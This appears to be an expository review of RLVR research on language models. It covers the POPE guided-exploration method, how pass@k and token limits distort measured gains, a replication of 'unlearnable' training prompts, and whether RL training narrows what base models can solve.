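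### Giving the model the start of a solution

Qu and colleagues propose a method, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), that makes the first success easier to get. For each hard problem, they take a solution written by a person or, in some cases, a stronger model, and cut it at several evenly spaced points. They show the base model the problem with the opening part of the solution and look for the shortest opening that leads to at least one correct attempt. If none does, they pick a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.

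Training uses equal numbers of guided and unguided versions of the problems. In the guided version, the prompt includes the opening of the written solution and an instruction to continue from it. The model writes the rest and earns a reward only if its final answer is correct. It is never trained to reproduce the written solution, and the test prompts don't include the opening.

One of their examples asks for the smallest upper bound on a sum of fractions built from n positive numbers. The opening defines the sum and suggests trying a sequence of powers of a small number x to see how large the sum can get. After training, the model considered extreme and repeating sequences without being shown the opening, although it didn't use the sequence of powers.

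Qu and colleagues think the skill transfers because the model often restates and re-derives the opening while it works. Guided attempts then pass through steps the model could also reach on its own. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or paraphrase the opening. It solved more problems with guidance, but its pass@32 without guidance was lower than under the original instruction. That supports their explanation, though the new instruction may also have changed the attempts in other ways.

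The training curves show that POPE solved more of the hard problems than any other run. Qu and colleagues report a gain in pass@8 of about 13% over the runs with easy problems, but don't say whether they mean percentage points. The plot's caption gives pass@8 at 16,000 tokens, but the discussion calls the results pass@32 before using pass@8 for the 13% gain. A separate plot shows pass@32 at 32,000 tokens, and the results table uses pass@16 from 64 attempts per problem.

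### How a pass@8 curve can mislead

Pass@8 and pass@32 can give very different results. A problem with a pass rate of 1% counts as solved 7.7% of the time with eight attempts and 27.5% of the time with 32. Someone who reads a pass@8 curve as pass@32 would think the model is much weaker than it is.

A small k can also make problems the model already solved occasionally look newly solved. Suppose that all 256 problems start with a pass rate of 1% and training raises it to 5%. Pass@8 rises from 7.7% to 33.7%, or from about 20 problems to 86. With 128 attempts per problem, the untrained model would already have solved 72% of the problems. Training has made each attempt five times as likely to succeed, which is useful but different from enabling the model to solve problems that were out of reach.

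These curves don't start at zero either. Given the base model's scores at 32,000 tokens, its pass@8 must be between 3.7% and 4.5%. The lower figure is half of its pass@16, because doubling the attempts can at most double the chance of a success. The upper figure assumes that every problem has the average pass rate of 0.57%. Reward on about 6% of the problems is a small increase over this baseline, although some of the base model's successes may need more than 16,000 tokens.

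Sampling noise adds to the difficulty. Qu and colleagues refer to problems in the entropy runs with no correct solution "among eight rollouts", which suggests that each point on the curve comes from one batch of eight attempts per problem, though elsewhere they write that they estimate pass@k from many more than k samples. If each problem independently has a chance q of at least one success, the standard error of the share solved is √(q(1 − q)/256).

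| Share solved in eight attempts | Standard error | 95% margin for the gap between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7% | 1.7 | ±4.6 |
| 20% | 2.5 | ±6.9 |
| 33% | 2.9 | ±8.1 |
| 50% | 3.1 | ±8.7 |

*Sampling error with 256 problems, in percentage points.*

These are upper limits, because the error is largest when every problem has the same chance of being solved. If the model always solved a fifth of the problems and never solved the rest, the share would be 20% every time. Still, a gap of four or five points between two runs at a single checkpoint could easily be noise. Noise would not explain a gap of 13 points, or a smaller gap that lasted through many checkpoints. More attempts per problem reduce the error. If every pass rate is 1%, estimating pass@8 from 32 attempts instead of eight about halves the standard error, from 1.7 points to 0.8.

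None of this accounts for how repeated training runs differ depending on which rare successes happen to turn up early. Qu and colleagues report one score for each setup.

The same caution applies when a model seems to lose the ability to solve a problem. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an earlier anonymous version of the POPE paper, tracked the share of problems with no success in 16 attempts. In an ordinary run, this share fell at first and later rose, while the share with 16 successes kept growing. The paper interprets the later rise as lost ability, but the model may still be able to solve these problems, only less often. If a problem's pass rate falls from 20% to 5%, the chance of 16 failures rises from 3% to 44%.

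### When more attempts finish

Qu and colleagues chose their problems using a limit of 32,000 tokens so that truncation wouldn't make easy problems look hard, but they measured their training curves with a limit of 16,000. If the base model occasionally solved a problem in 20,000 tokens, that problem would appear unsolved on the curve until training shortened the solution.

The effect can be large. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts finish within the limit and 5% of the finished ones are correct. The pass rate is 0.40 × 0.05 = 2%, and pass@8 is 15%. If training raises the share that finish to 90%, and 5% of those are still correct, the pass rate rises to 4.5% and pass@8 to 31%. On 256 problems, the number solved rises from about 38 to 79, although the model is no more accurate when it finishes.

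Published results show changes of this size. In *Expanding Reasoning Potential in Foundation Model by Learning Diverse Chains of Thought* (2025), reinforcement learning cut the truncation rate on AIME 2025 from 70.9% to 2.2% for one model and from 82.3% to 44.7% for another. Both models had first been trained on worked reasoning. In *GlyphBench* (2026), reinforcement learning on text-based games cut truncation on a separate set of reasoning problems from 22.6% to 6.5%, even with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The average answer shrank from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700.

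This can happen even when the reward doesn't depend explicitly on length, because unfinished attempts usually earn zero. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) found that training with a short limit was enough to shorten answers sharply. It also concluded that a substantial share of the attempts with zero reward were incomplete rather than wrong. *PAEC* (2026) used a limit of 3,072 tokens, which about a tenth of the attempts hit at the start of training, but this share soon became low.

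The worked example assumes that the newly finished attempts are correct as often as the others, but they may not be. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that most of a small reasoning model's answers that exceeded a limit of 32,000 tokens also exceeded a limit of 64,000. Such attempts may be stuck in a loop or on a wrong approach, and cutting them short would not make them correct. If only 1% of the newly finished attempts in the example were correct, pass@8 would rise from 15% to 18%. If 10% were correct, perhaps because long attempts were following good but slow approaches, it would rise to 44%.

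The example also assumes the same accuracy on every problem. At the other extreme, all finished attempts might be correct on 5% of the problems and wrong on the rest. Average accuracy among finished attempts is still 5%, but pass@8 rises only from 4.9% to 5.0%, because eight attempts were already enough to solve the few problems the model could solve. So truncation distorts pass@8 most when successes are rare and spread over many problems, as they tend to be on hard sets.

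Training can also shorten attempts while improving the reasoning. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) has a model answer several problems within one shared token limit. Average reward rose from 0.142 to 0.509 during training while the average length fell by 27%. We cannot tell from the success rate alone how much of such a gain comes from better reasoning. The success rate can even rise while the model gets worse. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), training with a limit of 1,024 tokens raised the solve rate at that limit from 5.5% to 19.3%, but accuracy on validation problems at 12,288 tokens fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

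### The re-test at 32,000 tokens

Qu and colleagues checked their curves by measuring pass@32 on the same hard problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. POPE again did best, and the run with easy problems again levelled off below the run on hard problems alone. So the order of the runs doesn't depend on the 16,000-token limit. The size of the gains is harder to compare, because the number of attempts and the token limit both differ between the two measurements.

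The results table gives a fuller picture. All of its scores are for problems without guidance.

| Training | Pass@1 on the hard set | Pass@16 on the hard set |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.57% | 7.42% |
| Hard problems only | 13.55% | 32.89% |
| Hard problems, with POPE | 15.50% | 42.53% |
| Hard + 256 easy problems | 8.22% | 23.81% |
| Hard + 256 easy problems, with POPE | 14.32% | 38.93% |
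| Hard + 1,000 easy problems | 2.24% | 25.12% |
| Hard + 1,000 easy problems, with POPE | 13.98% | 36.42% |

Most of the gain over the base model at 32,000 tokens must come from a higher chance of reaching the right answer, rather than from less truncation. Training on hard problems alone raised pass@1 by a factor of 24. If accuracy among finished attempts had stayed the same, the share of attempts that finish would have had to grow by the same factor, which is possible only if the base model finished at most 4.2% of its attempts. That is very unlikely at twice the output length recommended for this model.

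The comparison between POPE and training on hard problems alone is less secure. POPE's pass@1 is only 1.14 times as high, and the whole difference could be explained if 97% of its attempts finished, compared with 85% for the other run. The gap in pass@16 is harder to explain this way, because raising every problem's pass rate by 14% raises pass@16 by at most 14%, from 32.9% to 37.6%, and POPE reached 42.5%. The remaining five points suggest that POPE solved a wider range of problems, unless the additional finished attempts were concentrated on problems that the other model rarely solved.

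Truncation rates would settle much of this, but Qu and colleagues do not report them for either limit. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), which compares models before and after training, is an example of what to publish. It reports the share of answers that reach each limit, accuracy and pass@32 after excluding those answers, and the number of problems on which all 32 answers reached the limit. The last figure is important because the recalculated scores leave out those problems entirely.

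The re-test does not show how many of the problems became solvable only through training. If every problem had the base model's average pass rate, 64 attempts would solve about 31% of them, close to the 32.9% that the model trained only on hard problems solved in 16 attempts. But if all the base model's successes came from a fifth of the problems, as in the unequal example in the previous section, training must have made more problems solvable. Testing the base model with several hundred attempts per problem would help distinguish these cases, but the results table stops at 16.

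The trained models may also have learned the answers to particular problems, since the hard set is the training set. Competition problems provide an independent check. On the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), pass@1 rose from 29.1% to 31.0% with ordinary training on hard problems alone and to 37.8% with POPE. On AIME 2025, it rose from 48.1% to 49.6% with ordinary training and to 53.1% with POPE. POPE's gains carried over better than those from ordinary training, which raised pass@1 by 13 points on the hard set but by only about two points on each competition. Ordinary training did raise pass@16 on HMMT by almost 11 points.

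Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Off-Context GRPO* with another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 595 MATH problems that it had failed 64 times each. They trained three times with different random seeds. Pass@16 on these problems was 4.7% for the base model, 7.0% after ordinary training and 13.2% with their version of POPE, with a standard deviation between seeds of about half a percentage point. So POPE's advantage is larger than the variation between runs, and it also appears in a model that usually fails by finishing with a wrong answer. But ordinary training helped far less here, raising pass@1 only from 0.7% to 1.0%.

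Agrawal and colleagues also object that POPE rewards the model for attempts written with part of a solution in view, so training improves a different task from the one in the tests. Their own method reduces the credit for a correct attempt if the model would have been unlikely to write it without the guidance. With a smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters, POPE's lead over ordinary training on the hard set shrank to 3.5 points in pass@16. They suggest that small models transfer less from guided to unguided problems, but they trained the small model only once.

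### When pass@1 and pass@16 disagree

The two runs with easy problems but no guidance show how much the choice of k can matter. Pass@1 on the hard set was 8.22% with 256 easy problems but 2.24% with 1,000, a result Qu and colleagues describe as severe harm. Surprisingly, this nearly fourfold gap disappeared at 16 attempts. Pass@16 was 23.81% with 256 easy problems and 25.12% with 1,000, a difference within sampling error.

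This can happen if the successes are spread differently over the problems. Suppose that in each run, some share of the problems have the same pass rate and the rest have a pass rate of zero. Then only one combination of share and pass rate matches both scores.

| | Hard + 256 easy | Hard + 1,000 easy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hard problems with any chance of success | 24% | 45% |
| Pass rate on those problems | 34% | 5% |
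| Pass@1 | 8% | 2% |
| Pass@8 | 23% | 15% |
| Pass@16 | 24% | 25% |
| Pass@32 | 24% | 36% |

Real pass rates vary more than this, so the pass@8 and pass@32 values are only illustrative. In this example, the model trained with 256 easy problems solves fewer problems but does so reliably, while the other model solves more problems but succeeds on each one only rarely. The first model would be well ahead on a pass@8 curve but well behind on a pass@32 curve.

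The second run's low pass@1 may also have a simpler cause than interference. If training draws problems evenly, hard problems get only a fifth of the attempts when there are 1,000 easy ones, compared with half when there are 256, so the model would have had less practice on each hard problem in the same number of steps. Adding POPE to the larger mixture brought pass@1 back up to 13.98%, so a small share of hard problems does not by itself prevent learning. But POPE's guided versions also double the number of prompts based on hard problems, raising their share from about a fifth to a third.

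## Training prompts labelled unlearnable, measured again

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem until a rollout succeeds, and methods such as POPE try to make that first success more likely. In May, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) reported in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* that success may not be enough. Some training prompts occasionally earned a reward, but the model did not improve on them, and the paper concluded that the model represents these problems badly. In September, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with the smallest of the three original models in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*. The model did improve on the prompts, though slowly, and the list of "unlearnable" prompts depended heavily on how it was compiled.

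### Prompts that earn rewards but stay hard

Chen, He and Zhao call a prompt hard if the model solves it less than 10% of the time before training. They call a hard prompt unlearnable if, after training, at most three of 32 sampled rollouts (under 10%) are correct. They excluded prompts that never earned a reward during training. To reduce noise, they trained each model three times and kept only the prompts that fell into the same group every time.

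| Model and training problems | Unlearnable | Learnable | No reward in at least one run | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, easier MATH problems | 30.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, harder MATH problems | 21.9% | 31.6% | 37.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, DeepScaleR (40,000 problems) | 16.7% | 14.2% | 47.2% | 21.9% |

*Shares of the hard prompts.*

The remaining hard prompts, which fall outside the three published shares, earned rewards in all three runs, so they presumably counted as learnable in some runs and unlearnable in others. They make up about a fifth of the hard prompts for two of the models.

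A prompt can also improve substantially and still count as unlearnable under this definition. For example, if its pass rate rises from 1% to 9%, its pass@8 rises from 8% to 53%, but its label doesn't change. Chen, He and Zhao describe the threshold as a working tool and accept that some prompts will lie close to it.

### Attempts to make the prompts learnable

Chen, He and Zhao tested the obvious explanation, that successes on these prompts are too rare. They sampled 32 rollouts per prompt and trained on eight, always one correct and seven wrong, reusing earlier correct rollouts when needed. Learnable prompts then improved more slowly, but the gap between learnable and unlearnable prompts remained. Training on the unlearnable prompts alone, with 64 rollouts per group, didn't produce a meaningful improvement. Supervised training on 800 correct solutions from a larger model, 200 of them for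 unlearnable prompts, didn't either.

They also suspected that the parts of GRPO that keep updates small could be holding back correct rollouts that were very improbable to begin with. But correct rollouts on unlearnable prompts were about as probable as those on other prompts, and clipping affected all the groups about equally. Neither loosening the clipping nor removing the penalty for moving away from the original model made a difference.

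Chen, He and Zhao then compared gradients. A prompt's gradient is the direction in which training on it would change the model's parameters. If two prompts have similar gradients, training on one should help with the other. For 100 prompts from each group, they sampled 1,000 rollouts from the untrained model and averaged the gradients of the correct ones. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. Easy prompts had very similar gradients. The gradients of unlearnable prompts were not similar to each other or to those of the other groups.

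GPT-5-mini also graded the reasoning in correct rollouts on unlearnable prompts as worse. In one example, the task is to find the volume of a region in space. The model describes the region as a square, computes an area of 256, divides by eight without justification and gets 32, which happens to be the correct answer. Rewarding this rollout reinforces reasoning that will fail on other problems.

New practice problems did not help much either. GPT-5 wrote five similar problems for each unlearnable prompt and broke each prompt into smaller steps. The model learned the smaller steps faster than it had learned the learnable prompts, but this barely improved its results on the original prompts.

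### Slow improvement in new training runs

Chakma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,023 MATH prompts five times with different random seeds, and tracked reward on the groups of prompts that Chen, He and Zhao had published. Average reward on the unlearnable prompts rose by 0.042 per 100 training steps (95% interval 0.026 to 0.059), a little over a third of the 0.112 rise on the learnable prompts. On the easy prompts it rose by 0.380.

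Part of that improvement may be regression to the mean, since Chen, He and Zhao chose the prompts because of their poor results in earlier runs. The gap between the groups is more convincing because it reappeared in runs that weren't used to choose the groups.

Chakma and colleagues rely on the rate of improvement because the final averages are hard to interpret. The training program skips a prompt when all eight rollouts get the same reward, so the averages at the start and late in training cover different prompts. This could also affect the measured rate.

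The new runs were also shorter, with 12 passes through the data instead of the original script's 50, and used smaller batches and a lower token limit. Chen, He and Zhao saw sharp gains on some unlearnable prompts when they trained for longer, but accuracy on validation problems fell at the same time, so the model may have been memorising the answers.

### From 74 prompts to 228

Chakma and colleagues tried to rebuild the unlearnable group from their own runs to see how stable the label is. They sampled 128 rollouts per prompt from one fixed version of the model and found 292 prompts with a measured pass rate of at most 10%. They kept the same candidates and changed only the rule for excluding prompts without a reward.

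| Exclude a prompt if it had | Prompts left out of 292 |
|---|---|
| no reward in at least one of the five training runs | 74 |
| no reward in one particular run | 145 to 150, depending on the run |
| no success in the 128 later rollouts | 181 |
| no reward in any of the five runs | 228 |

The choice of run hardly changes the number of prompts, but the rule for combining runs changes it threefold. (The main text of the paper describes the 181 prompts as having no successes, but the appendix and the other counts show that each had at least one.)

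The counts also imply that 154 of the 292 prompts earned a reward in some runs and none in others. We would expect this when successes are rare. A prompt with a pass rate of 2% that the model attempts 50 times in each run has a 36% chance of earning no reward in a given run. The strict rule, which requires a reward in every run, would exclude this prompt 90% of the time. The lenient rule, which requires a reward in only one run, would exclude it less than 1% of the time.

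The strict rule matches the published one, except that Chen, He and Zhao combined three runs. With three runs, the rule would probably have left more than 74 prompts, so the gap between 74 and 228 overstates the uncertainty in their original list.

The strict rule removed 218 prompts for lack of a reward, but the model solved 116 of them at least once in the 128 later rollouts. The other 102 may be solvable too, since 128 failures do not rule out a low pass rate.

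Adding more runs does not bring the list closer to the true set of prompts with pass rates below 10%. A prompt stays on the list only if it scores at most three out of 32 in every run. A prompt with a pass rate of 5% does so 93% of the time in one run but only 68% of the time in all five. For a pass rate of 8%, also below the threshold, these chances are 75% and 24%. As the number of runs grows, only prompts with a pass rate near zero stay on the list, and the rule about rewards removes those, so with enough runs the list would be empty.

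Chakma and colleagues saw early signs of this in their data. Of the prompts that all five runs labelled difficult, 97.6% were also difficult in the 128-rollout evaluation. But of the prompts that were difficult in that evaluation, only 54.1% were labelled difficult by all five runs. Requiring all five runs to agree therefore produces a reliable list of very hard prompts but misses many closer to the threshold.

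### Resampling the same model

The lists from different training runs might differ because training taught the models different things, or only because the rollouts differed. Chakma and colleagues separated these by evaluating the same model twice. They compared the two lists by their Jaccard agreement, which is the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

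Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. Two lists of 100 prompts that share 80 score 80/120, or 0.67.

With 32 rollouts per prompt, agreement was 0.798 between two evaluations of the same model and 0.751 between models from different runs. Resampling the same model therefore gives a disagreement of 0.202, about 81% of the 0.249 disagreement between runs. With 128 rollouts, the share is about 74%, though this comes from a single pair of runs.

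The same kind of noise can make a model seem to learn new problems. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,024 prompts and counted a prompt as solved if any of 64 rollouts was correct. Over a few training steps, an average of 120 prompts went from unsolved to solved and 116 went the other way, a net gain of four.

### What a stable label costs

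Chakma and colleagues worked out how many rollouts a reproducible label needs. Let q be the chance that a prompt with pass rate p counts as difficult, meaning that at most 10% of its N rollouts are correct. In two independent evaluations, the prompt appears on both lists with probability q² and on at least one with probability 2q − q². The expected agreement is approximately

J = (average of q²) / (average of 2q − q²)

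where both averages run over all the prompts. The calculation needs the distribution of true pass rates, which Chakma and colleagues estimated from the 128-rollout data with a method that allows for sampling noise.

| Rollouts per prompt | Predicted Jaccard agreement | Share of one list that reappears on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 77% |
| 16 | 0.73 | 84% |
| about 40 | 0.80 | 89% |
| 128 | 0.88 | 93% |
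| 242 | 0.90 | 95% |
| 2,111 | 0.95 | 97% |

*The last column assumes lists of equal length. The figures for 242 and 2,111 rollouts are extrapolations.*

An agreement of 0.90 would take about 248,000 rollouts for the 1,023 prompts. Before sampling, Chakma and colleagues recorded predicted agreements of 0.813 for 40 rollouts and 0.840 for 64. The measured values were 0.845 and 0.874, both within the predicted intervals. Both predictions were slightly low, so reaching 0.90 may take somewhat fewer rollouts than estimated.

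Researchers often use far fewer rollouts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, classifies a problem as hard if all eight rollouts fail. A 10% threshold is equivalent with eight rollouts, because one success is a 12.5% success rate. In the setting that Chakma and colleagues studied, almost a quarter of the prompts classified as hard by this rule would no longer be classified as hard in a repeat evaluation.

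The effect depends on how many prompts have pass rates near the threshold. The table gives the chance that a prompt counts as difficult under four ways of sampling.

| True pass rate | 8 rollouts | 32 rollouts | 128 rollouts, pooled | Four blocks of 32, all below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 66% | 93% | 99% | 74% |
| 8% | 51% | 75% | 78% | 31% |
| 12% | 36% | 45% | 22% | 4% |
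| 20% | 17% | 9% | 0.1% | 0% |

If half the prompts had a pass rate of 1% and the other half 50%, 32 rollouts would give an agreement above 0.99. Prompts with pass rates of 8% or 12% remain uncertain even after 128 rollouts, so a dataset with many of them needs a much larger sample. Chakma and colleagues confirmed that predicting agreement requires accounting for the spread of pass rates. When they assumed that every prompt had the same pass rate, their predictions were off by 0.19 to 0.53, even though that rate gave the right number of difficult prompts.

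The last two columns of the table show why pooling helps. Both use 128 rollouts and allow the same share of successes (12 out of 128 when pooled, or three out of 32 in each block). But the block rule excludes a prompt if any of its four blocks exceeds the limit. A prompt with a pass rate of 5% may succeed six times in 128 rollouts and still be excluded because four of those successes fell in the same block. Two evaluations would disagree about this prompt 39% of the time with blocks and 2% with pooling. Blocks are more consistent for a prompt at 12%, because they apply a stricter test overall. On the real prompts, agreement was 0.877 with pooling and 0.791 with blocks.

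More rollouts can make the label slightly less stable, because the number of successes is a whole number. The label allows at most one success in ten rollouts, a cutoff of 10%. It also allows only one in nineteen, which lowers the cutoff to 5.3%, and the predicted agreement falls from 0.742 to 0.723. Comparisons between labels based on different numbers of rollouts should therefore use the actual cutoff rather than the nominal 10%.

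### A token limit that mattered little

Chakma and colleagues trained and evaluated with a limit of 1,024 tokens, while Chen, He and Zhao had allowed 5,120. To check whether truncation had made some prompts look difficult, Chakma and colleagues evaluated all 1,023 prompts again with 128 rollouts per prompt, each up to 5,120 tokens long.

Raising the token limit reduced the truncation rate from 9.6% to 3.2% but hardly changed the list of difficult prompts. Agreement between the lists at the two limits was 0.898 (95% interval 0.864 to 0.931), and agreement between two evaluations at the same limit was 0.877 (0.840 to 0.913). Any effect of the limit was therefore too small to distinguish from the effect of drawing new rollouts.

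This is plausible because few additional rollouts finished, and they would have to be correct fairly often to move a prompt across the threshold. Suppose a prompt has a pass rate of 5%, and another 6% of its rollouts finish at the higher limit. If a fifth of these are correct, the pass rate rises only to 6.2%.

The result does not carry over to training, where the token limit also affects which prompts ever earn a reward, which rollouts the model learns from and how long its later answers are. Chakma and colleagues did not repeat the training at 5,120 tokens. The counts of 74 and 228 prompts and the rates of improvement all depend on rewards from training at the lower limit.

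Even for evaluation, the result applies only to this model. When Chakma and colleagues tested the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B under their token limit, 79% of the rollouts contained no readable answer and two thirds of the prompts counted as difficult. They left the larger model out of their validation because its list of difficult prompts would have mostly reflected the token limit.

### Gradients averaged over eight rollouts

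The comparison of gradients also has a sampling problem, because each prompt's gradient is an average over its correct rollouts and hard prompts have fewer of them. Chakma and colleagues sampled 200 rollouts per prompt and found a median of eight correct ones for unlearnable prompts and 65 for easy prompts. An average over eight rollouts is much noisier than one over 65, and noise makes two gradients look less alike.

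A simple approximation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that the true gradients of two prompts have a cosine similarity of c, and that we average K correct rollouts for each. If the noise in different rollouts is independent, then

measured similarity ≈ c / (1 + s/K)

where s is the variance of a single rollout's gradient divided by the squared length of the true gradient. With c = 0.6 and s = 20, the measured similarity is 0.17 for K = 8 and 0.46 for K = 65. One group would look 2.7 times as similar as the other, although the true similarity is the same in both.

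In the original comparison, gradients were 2.33 times as similar among easy prompts as among unlearnable ones. When Chakma and colleagues repeated it with 11 correct rollouts for every prompt, the ratio fell to 1.54, with a 95% interval from 1.26 to 1.88. Unequal numbers of correct rollouts therefore account for a good part of the gap, but a clear difference remains.

The matched ratio covers only the 28 of the 71 unlearnable prompts in this analysis that had 11 correct rollouts. These are the easier ones, and the gap could be larger or smaller for the rest. Matching also does not equalise s. If the correct rollouts on unlearnable prompts contain many different mistakes, their gradients may vary more, and the average would still be noisier at the same K.

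This problem should affect the original comparison less, because Chen, He and Zhao sampled 1,000 rollouts per prompt. At the same pass rates, they would have had about 40 correct rollouts for a typical unlearnable prompt and 325 for an easy one. With the example's values of c and s, sampling noise alone would then produce a ratio of 1.4 instead of 2.7.

### Why the prompts might learn slowly

The unlearnable prompts also contributed to fewer updates, an average of 2.1 steps per run compared with 3.1 for learnable prompts and 5.3 for easy ones. Per contributing step, they improved at about 55% of the learnable prompts' rate, compared with 38% without this adjustment. Fewer updates could therefore explain part of the gap, but slow improvement also causes fewer updates, because most groups of attempts at a prompt contain no success when its success rate stays near zero.

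They probably do not explain all of it. Chakma and colleagues found that 35 of the 156 prompts in this analysis were used in at least as many updates as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly. The experiment in which Chen, He and Zhao gave every prompt one correct rollout per group also suggests this. It compared group averages, so a few mislabelled prompts would not have changed the result much. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards is not the cause either, since it makes updates for unlearnable prompts about 17% larger than those for easy prompts.

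Lucky answers remain a possible cause. If many correct rollouts reach the answer through faulty reasoning, training has little sound reasoning to reinforce. Chakma and colleagues could not test this because they had not saved the text of the training rollouts.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) offers a more general explanation. The researchers sorted MATH prompts by how often a trained version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved them in 64 attempts, then trained a separate model on each group. The models improved little on the harder groups, even when they trained on nothing else. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning barely changes a model's internal representations, so it mainly improves results on problems that those representations already handle well. On this view, the hard prompts need not be unusual in any other way. The evidence is limited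 because each setup was run only once. The sorting also used results from after training, so the hardest group consisted of prompts on which an earlier run had already made little progress.

The finding that some rewarded prompts learn much more slowly than others is therefore well supported for small models, but "unlearnable" is too strong a word, and the cause has not been established. An unstable label may do less harm in training than in research on particular prompts. Chakma and colleagues compared two versions of the difficulty rule, one that removed 5% of the usable training signal and one that removed 27.6%. The resulting models' accuracy on held-out problems differed by less than one percentage point, too little for the experiment to measure reliably.

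## Base models compared with their reinforcement-trained versions at large k

If RLVR mostly improves results on problems that a model already handles, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, its advantage should shrink as the number of attempts grows. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models often overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but narrows the range of problems it can solve at all. Other researchers have objected that lucky guesses inflate large-k scores, that token limits affect the two models unequally, and that many of the crossovers are too small to distinguish from noise.

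### The curves that cross

Yue and colleagues compared openly available reinforcement-trained models with their base models. Most of the mathematics models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, whose developers trained them with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems, rewarding only correct answers. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. The researchers sampled rollouts of up to 16,384 tokens at a temperature of 0.6, with k up to 1,024. They gave each base model and its trained version the same instructions, with no worked examples that might have helped the base model.

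On every mathematics benchmark, the base model overtook its reinforcement-trained version as k increased. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems that includes a lot of physics, the 32B base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which do particularly well on AIME 2024. On that benchmark, the trained model started nearly 30 points ahead, but the base model eventually overtook it. Programming and visual mathematics problems gave similar curves.

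Pass rates on individual problems show how this happens. On Minerva, training Qwen2.5-7B increased the number of problems with a pass rate near 1 and reduced the number with a rate of 0.1 or 0.2, but it also increased the number with no successes. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

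Less varied sampling accounts for only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its much larger and stronger R1 model, had a much higher pass@k than its base model at every k measured.

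Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model could already have written the trained model's solutions. Their evidence is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive token of a text. The base model gave the trained model's answers perplexities as low as those of its own most typical answers. But this test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model to each problem. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so a single token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only about 1%. A solution can therefore have low perplexity under the base model and still depend on a step that the base model almost never produces.

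Yue and colleagues also read solutions by hand to check for lucky guesses. On GSM8K, they took the problems that each model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts. Each model had 25 such problems, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of the base model's and 23 of the trained model's. On AIME 2024, the base model had seven such problems. The researchers set one aside as ambiguous and found sound reasoning on five of the other six, compared with four of six for the trained model. The samples are small, but they show that the base model's rare successes were not all lucky guesses.

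### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a pass rate of 0.1%. Its pass@128 would be 12%, and its pass@1,024 would be 64%.

Guessing can create a crossover between two models that are equally unable to solve a problem. Suppose the base model makes many different mistakes, one of which leads to the right number once in 500 attempts, while the trained model gives the same wrong answer every time. The base model then scores only 0.2% at k = 1 but 87% at k = 1,024, while the trained model scores zero at both.

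Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, found examples of correct answers reached through incorrect reasoning. One AIME problem concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model Qwen2.5-32B treated the rhombus as a square, misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, and still reached the correct answer, 480.

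CoT-Pass@K is a proposed measure that is stricter than pass@k. It counts a rollout as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, are correct. The counting estimator is otherwise the same as for pass@k. For example, if four of 1,024 rollouts have the right answer but only one of those has sound reasoning, estimated pass@512 is 0.94 and estimated CoT-Pass@512 is 0.50.

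Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes overtook it. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially wide on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model soon found sound solutions too. Training did not improve results on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because DAPO's training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

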